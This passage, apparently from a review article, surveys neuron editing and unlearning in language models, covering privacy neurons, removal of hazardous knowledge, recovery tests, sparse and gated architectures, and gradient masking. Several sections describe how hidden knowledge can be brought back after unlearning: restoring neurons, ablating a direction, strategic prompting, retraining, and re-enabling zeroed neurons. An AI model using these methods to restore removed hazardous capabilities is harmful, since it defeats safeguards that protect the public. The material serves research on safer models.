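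More recent work weakens the case that memorization depends on only a few neurons. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) looked for verbatim memorization in attention weights and found that short-range connections in the last layers control the exact wording of memorized tokens. An editor who searches only the MLP layers would miss these connections. Boglioni and colleagues tested the idea behind INJ on a much larger scale, using invented people, and found that existing methods did little better than chance.

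Activation steering, the subject of the 2025 paper on mitigating memorization, may stop a model from reciting a passage, but anyone with the weights can run the model without steering.

### Privacy neurons

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of knowledge neurons to private data. Their method uses gradient-based attribution to find "privacy neurons" associated with a piece of private information, then sets those neurons' activations to zero. A second component combines the results for many pieces of information to handle them in a batch. They also studied how the neurons relate to memorization across model sizes, training times and prompts.

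After an editor switches off the privacy neurons, other neurons may still supply the same phone number, as with knowledge neurons. Anyone with the model's file can also switch the privacy neurons back on, unless the editor has zeroed those neurons' output vectors in the file.

In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap traced 18 facts. For 15 of them, removing the fact took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The remaining neurons apparently still indicated a famous Latin American writer. An edit to private data could fail in the same way, replacing one person's details with somebody else's.

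Newer methods have moved away from zeroing whole neurons. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) breaks MLP vectors into features, finds those associated with a concept, and removes only those features from the weights. In principle, a neuron can lose one concept and keep the others. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on the erased concept fell to as low as 7.7%. The paper reports improvements over leading methods of up to 31% in specificity and up to 38% in robustness, but only modest gains in erasure. These are best-case figures, and the tests targeted general concepts rather than individual people's data.

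*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares DEPN's method of choosing what to change with several others. It argues that a location found before training can go out of date as training changes the model, and reports better results for its own "Future Mechanistic" localization. Part of the comparison uses arithmetic, so it tests the choice of weights more than the protection of private data.

### Hazardous knowledge

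Hazardous knowledge is harder to define than a phone number because much of it also has good uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help someone patch a vulnerability or exploit it. "Unlearning" methods train a finished model to forget such material while keeping its other abilities.

Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had already been through unlearning to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide this knowledge instead of removing it.

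The benchmark, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. A model normally answers with a letter from A to D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, which is the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had been able to answer before unlearning.

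If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the models shouldn't have done so much better at ranking the answers than at choosing a letter. Ranking the right answer first doesn't prove knowledge by itself, because the wording of a wrong answer can reveal that it's wrong, so a model that had never learned the material might also do better than 25%.

Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after unlearning and found two ways in which the methods lowered the scores. In one, seen in some of the models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger, an input that switches on a hidden behavior, and disrupts the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the normal test seem to work this way.

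In other models, the right answer emerges partway through the layers and then disappears near the output. Four methods, including SimNPO, had this effect. They increased the activations of neurons that fire on all kinds of text, typically by 3 to 50 times. Those neurons aren't specific to cybersecurity, so they can't be where the cybersecurity knowledge was.

Two interventions suggest that the knowledge is still in the model after an edit. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. However, the restored neurons might themselves have contained some of the missing knowledge.

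The other intervention avoids that problem. Unlearning had shifted the models' internal signals in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. In models from two methods, removing that direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction shared by all the questions can't supply a different answer to each, so the answers must have come from the rest of the model. A low score on the full-text test therefore doesn't prove that unlearning removed the answers either.

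Neurons worked better for finding and steering behavior. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled data. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did.

They also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to identify hidden behaviors in 58 fine-tuned models. It succeeded in 40% of audits when it saw only the models' outputs, 61% when it could also push a model along the main direction of its fine-tuning changes, and 75% when neuron readings were added. The same model graded the audits, so the exact percentages are less certain than the ranking. None of these uses requires a neuron to be the only source of an output. A neuron can be a good warning sign for a behavior even if silencing it wouldn't stop the behavior.

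### What would count as removal

To show that an edit removed information, researchers have to try to recover it, and not only with the prompt used for the edit. In a Microsoft Research study from November 2026, models appeared to have forgotten certain information when given standard tests. When the researchers varied the questions and used strategic prompts, they recovered those facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

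*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) appears to describe the same work. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and then applied six unlearning methods. A second model wrote prompts to draw out the unlearned facts and refined those prompts based on the results. It had not been trained on TOFU, so it couldn't have put the answers into the prompts.

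Conversation can also bring back forgotten answers. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested recall of 40 forgotten TOFU facts after giving the model other true facts about the same author, or after a longer exchange. One such exchange completely undid SimNPO's unlearning. The longer exchange was meant to imitate a user who deliberately reintroduces the forgotten knowledge, so the model may have repeated some of the recovered text rather than recalled it. The paper also proposes a competing method, which leaked the least.

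Testing an edited model in other languages would help show whether the edit removed a fact or only hid a word. If the fact is gone, the model should fail to recall it in every language in which it used to know it. An edit that lowers the logit of "Spain" needn't affect "España". But Yona and colleagues often found the same neuron for "Paris" when they wrote the name in other scripts, so an edit at that earlier stage might affect answers in several languages.

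Light retraining is a harder test. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tested them on others that couldn't be deduced from these, so that the retraining itself couldn't teach the models the answers. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, as 凤凰网 reports. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites several other studies in which unlearning failed after a few steps of retraining.

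An edit can pass any one of these tests without removing anything:

| Test | How a hidden answer could escape it |
|---|---|
| The original prompt | A new answer outweighs the old one |
| Paraphrases | The edit lowers the old answer's logit on every prompt about the subject |
| Other languages | Any text about the subject disrupts the computation |
| Probability of the full answer | The same disruption lowers the right answer's rank |
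| Light retraining on other facts | The retraining is too short, or too different, to undo the disruption |

SimNPO's results depended heavily on the test. The method resisted recovery of phone numbers in Boglioni and colleagues' experiment, but a single conversation reversed its unlearning on the TOFU benchmark.

The best standard of comparison is a model that never learned the information. Let $A$ be accuracy on facts left out of the retraining, after all three models have had the same retraining:

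$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{never learned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never learned}}}$$

Suppose the original model scores 80% and the model that never learned the facts scores 30%. An edited model that scores 70% has recovered 80% of the difference, so the edit mostly hid the knowledge. An edited model that scores 32% has recovered only 4% of it, which is good evidence of removal.

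This comparison is easy with invented people, because researchers can train a second model without text about them. For knowledge scattered through a large model's original training text, they would have to filter that text and train another large model from scratch. Until someone does that, a developer can treat the knowledge as hidden and add other protections, such as the input and output filters that *Position* recommends. Those filters work only while the developer controls access to the model, because anyone who downloads its weights can run it without them.

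## Can a model be trained so that its neurons are easier to edit?

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping its neurons' functions separate, so the side effects of editing neurons aren't surprising. Some researchers have changed the training. One approach limits what every neuron can do, in the hope of making them all easier to understand and edit. Another reserves certain neurons for a subject that someone may later want to delete.

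### Cutting most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model reads from and writes to just a few dimensions of the residual stream, which limits what an edit to it can disturb.

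The researchers then looked for the smallest part of a model that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A pruning program fixed as many units as possible at their average activations while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

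In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron fires on both single and double opening marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The two neurons and the parts of the head they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them. Someone editing the model could inspect the other 32 for possible side effects. By comparison, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights.

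Setting most of a model's weights to zero has major drawbacks. For a given total size, a model with more zeros predicts text less well. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights needs matrices with 10 billion entries in total. The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

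### Readable circuits can be wrong

In February 2026, a researcher in an Anthropic fellowship program replicated the main result on simple English sentences. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But some of the circuits didn't match how the full model worked.

One test used a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The pruning program found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned such a rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 units. Choosing which units to remove can apparently create a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

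The circuits also failed to predict the model's behavior on new sentences. In one task, the text mentioned two people, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many circuits gave the wrong answer when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%.

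A unit's role can change when the rest of the model is pruned away. In one circuit, a unit was negative on female names, but in the full model it was positive on male names, so someone who planned an edit from the circuit would have misjudged when the unit fires. The researcher attributes this to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. In a sparse model, an editor can still list all of a neuron's connections without pruning.

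### Units that switch on or off

Sparse weights limit a neuron's connections but not how it fires. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, instead changed the neurons themselves in a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters. Each unit computes two numbers between 0 and 1 from the residual stream $x$:

$$A = \sigma(w_a \cdot x), \qquad B = \sigma(w_b \cdot x)$$

Its activation is either $AB$, which is high only when both numbers are high, or $A(1-B)$, which is high when $A$ is high and $B$ is low.

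To make the units easy to read, Oskin penalized values near the middle of the range. With $v$ for either number, the penalty is $v(1-v)$, which is zero at 0 and 1. On average, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}(v)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of $v$. A number that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. But a number that is always 0 also has a penalty of zero, and it carries no information. In the first version of the model, most of the numbers got stuck like this, and only 2% were both decisive and responsive to the input. A second penalty, on low variance, raised this to 25%. Letting each unit blend in some of an ordinary neuron's behavior raised it to 78%. The resulting model performed about as well as an ordinary one of the same size.

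Oskin then edited output vectors so that a unit promoted a chosen token whenever it fired. After adjusting the edits to be equally effective, Oskin measured how much the model's predictions changed at positions where the unit did not fire, and compared this with the same edits in an ordinary model:

| Layers | Reduction in side effects where the unit is silent |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.4 times |
| 3–5 | 2.9 times |
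| 6–8 | 184 times |
| 9–11 | 52 times |

These numbers overstate how precise the edits are. Across all positions, including those where the unit fires, the total change was only about 1.4 times as large in the ordinary model. The new units mainly keep an edit from affecting text where they should be inactive, which doesn't help if one unit is active for two unrelated subjects.

The two-part design helps more with that problem. In one unit, Oskin set $A$ to respond to "king" and $B$ to respond to "France". The product reached 0.35 when both were present and was zero when either was missing. A neuron dedicated to a single fact would need the same selectivity. The gated neurons in current models also multiply two numbers, but those numbers have no upper limit, so a very large one can make up for a small one.

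Duplication was another problem, because changing one concept meant editing a median of 562 units that fired together. Oskin retrained the model with a penalty on correlations between units, after which the same kind of edit took only one unit and had far smaller side effects. The retrained model predicted text as well as before, but the share of decisive, responsive numbers fell to 62%. Oskin suspects that a model whose units share less may be worse at combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, but hasn't tested this. The experiments used a small model, with only one training run for each version.

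### Editing without special training

Ordinary neurons are easier to edit than these comparisons might suggest. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin mainly studied an ordinary model with the same design as GPT-2 Small. One experiment multiplied the activation of a single component, either a neuron or one channel of an attention head, at the position where the model makes its prediction. In 97% of 360 edits, this moved the tokens favored by the component's weights more than those favored by other components.

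Adding a new association was less reliable. The spare neuron that moved a token from 578th place to first was one of the successes. Oskin tried seven pairs of tokens at 12 depths and seven strengths. An edit counted as successful only if it brought the second token into the top ten after the first, did not make that token more likely elsewhere, and raised the loss by less than 10%. By this standard, 32% of neuron edits worked, compared with 10% of edits to attention channels. Some failures were inevitable because the test included strengths that were too weak or too strong.

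Attention is harder to edit because a head averages information from many positions, which dilutes the edit. In the best example, an attention channel had to be edited eight times as strongly as a neuron, and the edit raised the model's loss by about 10%. Editing which positions the head attends to works better. Oskin made a head in layer 8 mark the word "did" and a neuron in layer 10 respond to the mark by promoting "good". This moved "good" from 920th place to third where the head fired and slightly lowered its rank elsewhere. An edit through attention can therefore be local, but it takes more parts, and this one added 0.111 to the loss.

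Neurons that are easier to read can be a sign of a model that predicts text worse, and they can also be harder to edit. In the same paper, Oskin trained the ordinary model eight times with different random seeds, and three runs ended with much worse text prediction. Those three models scored 41% to 49% on a test of how well a neuron's weights identify the tokens that activate it, while the successful runs scored 34% to 38%. When Oskin replaced the activation function with a sigmoid, the neurons' inputs became easier to read, but the neurons were never completely inactive, so adding an association required a second edit to keep it from appearing everywhere.

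### Reserving neurons for a subject

A developer can delete a whole subject from a model without understanding the neurons involved, as long as they know which ones to delete. During training, each example produces a gradient for every weight, which the optimizer uses to adjust that weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked or reduced some of these gradients depending on the text, so that chosen text mainly changed chosen parts of the model.

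Researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters, sending the gradients for the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension also promoted "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", whose gradients they hadn't routed. They call this "absorption", meaning that once part of a model has learned something, it also handles related text and learns from it. Absorption is useful for removing a broad subject, because developers don't have to label every relevant passage, but it would be a problem for anyone who wanted to edit "California" alone.

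In their largest language model, which had 700 million parameters, they routed 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94. A short period of further training on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. After they also retrained the model on two virology examples, its loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on virology text but only 0.03 higher on web text.

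The model had evidently come to rely on the reserved neurons for other purposes. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a similar problem with using gradient masks to separate memorized passages from general knowledge. The masked model was worse than an ordinary one even before the memorization neurons were deleted, and it became more dependent on them as training went on.

### Selective gradient masking

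Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with this by also training the model to work without the reserved weights. In each block of a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. They trained the model on Wikipedia and treated each article in one of three ways:

| Article | Reserved weights while the model reads | Weights that training can change |
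|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | On | Only the reserved ones |
| Labeled as another subject | Off | All the others |
| Unlabeled | On | All |

After training, the reserved weights were set to zero. At any given level of general ability, the model was then worse at predicting biology text than models trained without the biology articles. It also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained without articles on those subjects. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

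To test whether the biology was really gone, the researchers retrained each model on biology until it matched a model that had never had anything removed. RMU is a standard unlearning method that changes a finished model. Weak filtering left out only biology articles, while strict filtering also left out related subjects. The original dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the amounts needed to relearn it were:

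| Method | Biology tokens needed | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filtering | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filtering | 92 million | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 67% |

By this test, deleting the reserved weights worked about as well as never training the model on the articles. Part of the advantage over weak filtering may come from the masked model being slightly worse in general.

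The method also works when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled, and then tried to remove the model's Spanish. After the edit, the rest of the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabeled text. They also measured gradients and found that the unlabeled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, as absorption predicts.

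### Larger models and several subjects

These were small models, and the tests measured only how well they predicted text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small group of neurons to every MLP layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch off any combination of these modules after training, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Filtering the training text instead would require a separate run for each version.

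The modular models closely matched filtered ones at every size tested, and the removed knowledge was harder to restore in larger models. When half of the training text had no labels, the modular method removed knowledge much more effectively than filtering. Without a subject's module, the model predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model.

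Even 60% is far from complete ignorance, because a model that has never read a virology paper can still predict much of one from its knowledge of English and general science. Deletion can at best make a model like one that never saw the text, and that may not be enough if the dangerous knowledge follows from things the model needs for other work. The retraining tests were also limited to about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data could partly restore even a filtered model.

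### Choosing what to remove in advance

A developer who reserves neurons for biology can later delete biology, but can't use the same method to delete one person's address on request, because reserving a region for every person would take too much space. Boglioni and colleagues confined the details of invented people to randomly chosen weights, giving each group of people a share of the available weights. Models with shares of 1% or 2% didn't memorize the details well enough to use, and memorization became reliable only at 5%. Whole neurons may hold information more efficiently than scattered weights, but a model clearly doesn't have room for millions of regions of that size.

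*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the regions overlap. Its 1-billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons in each MLP layer and a pool of 8,000 others. For each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles, a random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 neurons from the pool. Facts that appear in many articles tend to end up in the shared neurons, while facts from a single article tend to end up in the neurons picked for that article.

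When the researchers switched off an article's set of neurons and used the most similar article's set instead, the model lost most of the facts found only in the removed article but kept those that other articles also mentioned. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two standard unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. Developers don't have to predict which article they will need to remove, but they must divide the text into sources before training.

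The overlap makes permanent deletion harder. Each neuron in the pool belongs to the sets of about 75,000 articles ($6{,}000{,}000 \times 100 / 8{,}000$). Permanently zeroing one article's neurons removes 1/80 of the pool, and 55 such deletions would remove about half of it. The experiments avoided this by leaving the weights unchanged and not activating the article's set. But anyone who has the weights and knows the title could work out which neurons to switch back on.

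These deletion methods remove what a model learned from certain text but don't replace one answer with another, so correcting the capital of Turkey would still take an ordinary edit. A user can also supply the deleted information in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect this to work against their method, as it does against filtering.

For a developer who already plans to train a new model and knows which broad subjects are dangerous, using a few percent more computing power seems reasonable to get deletion that resists retraining. The method is much less attractive to someone with a finished model, who would have to train it again from scratch. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.
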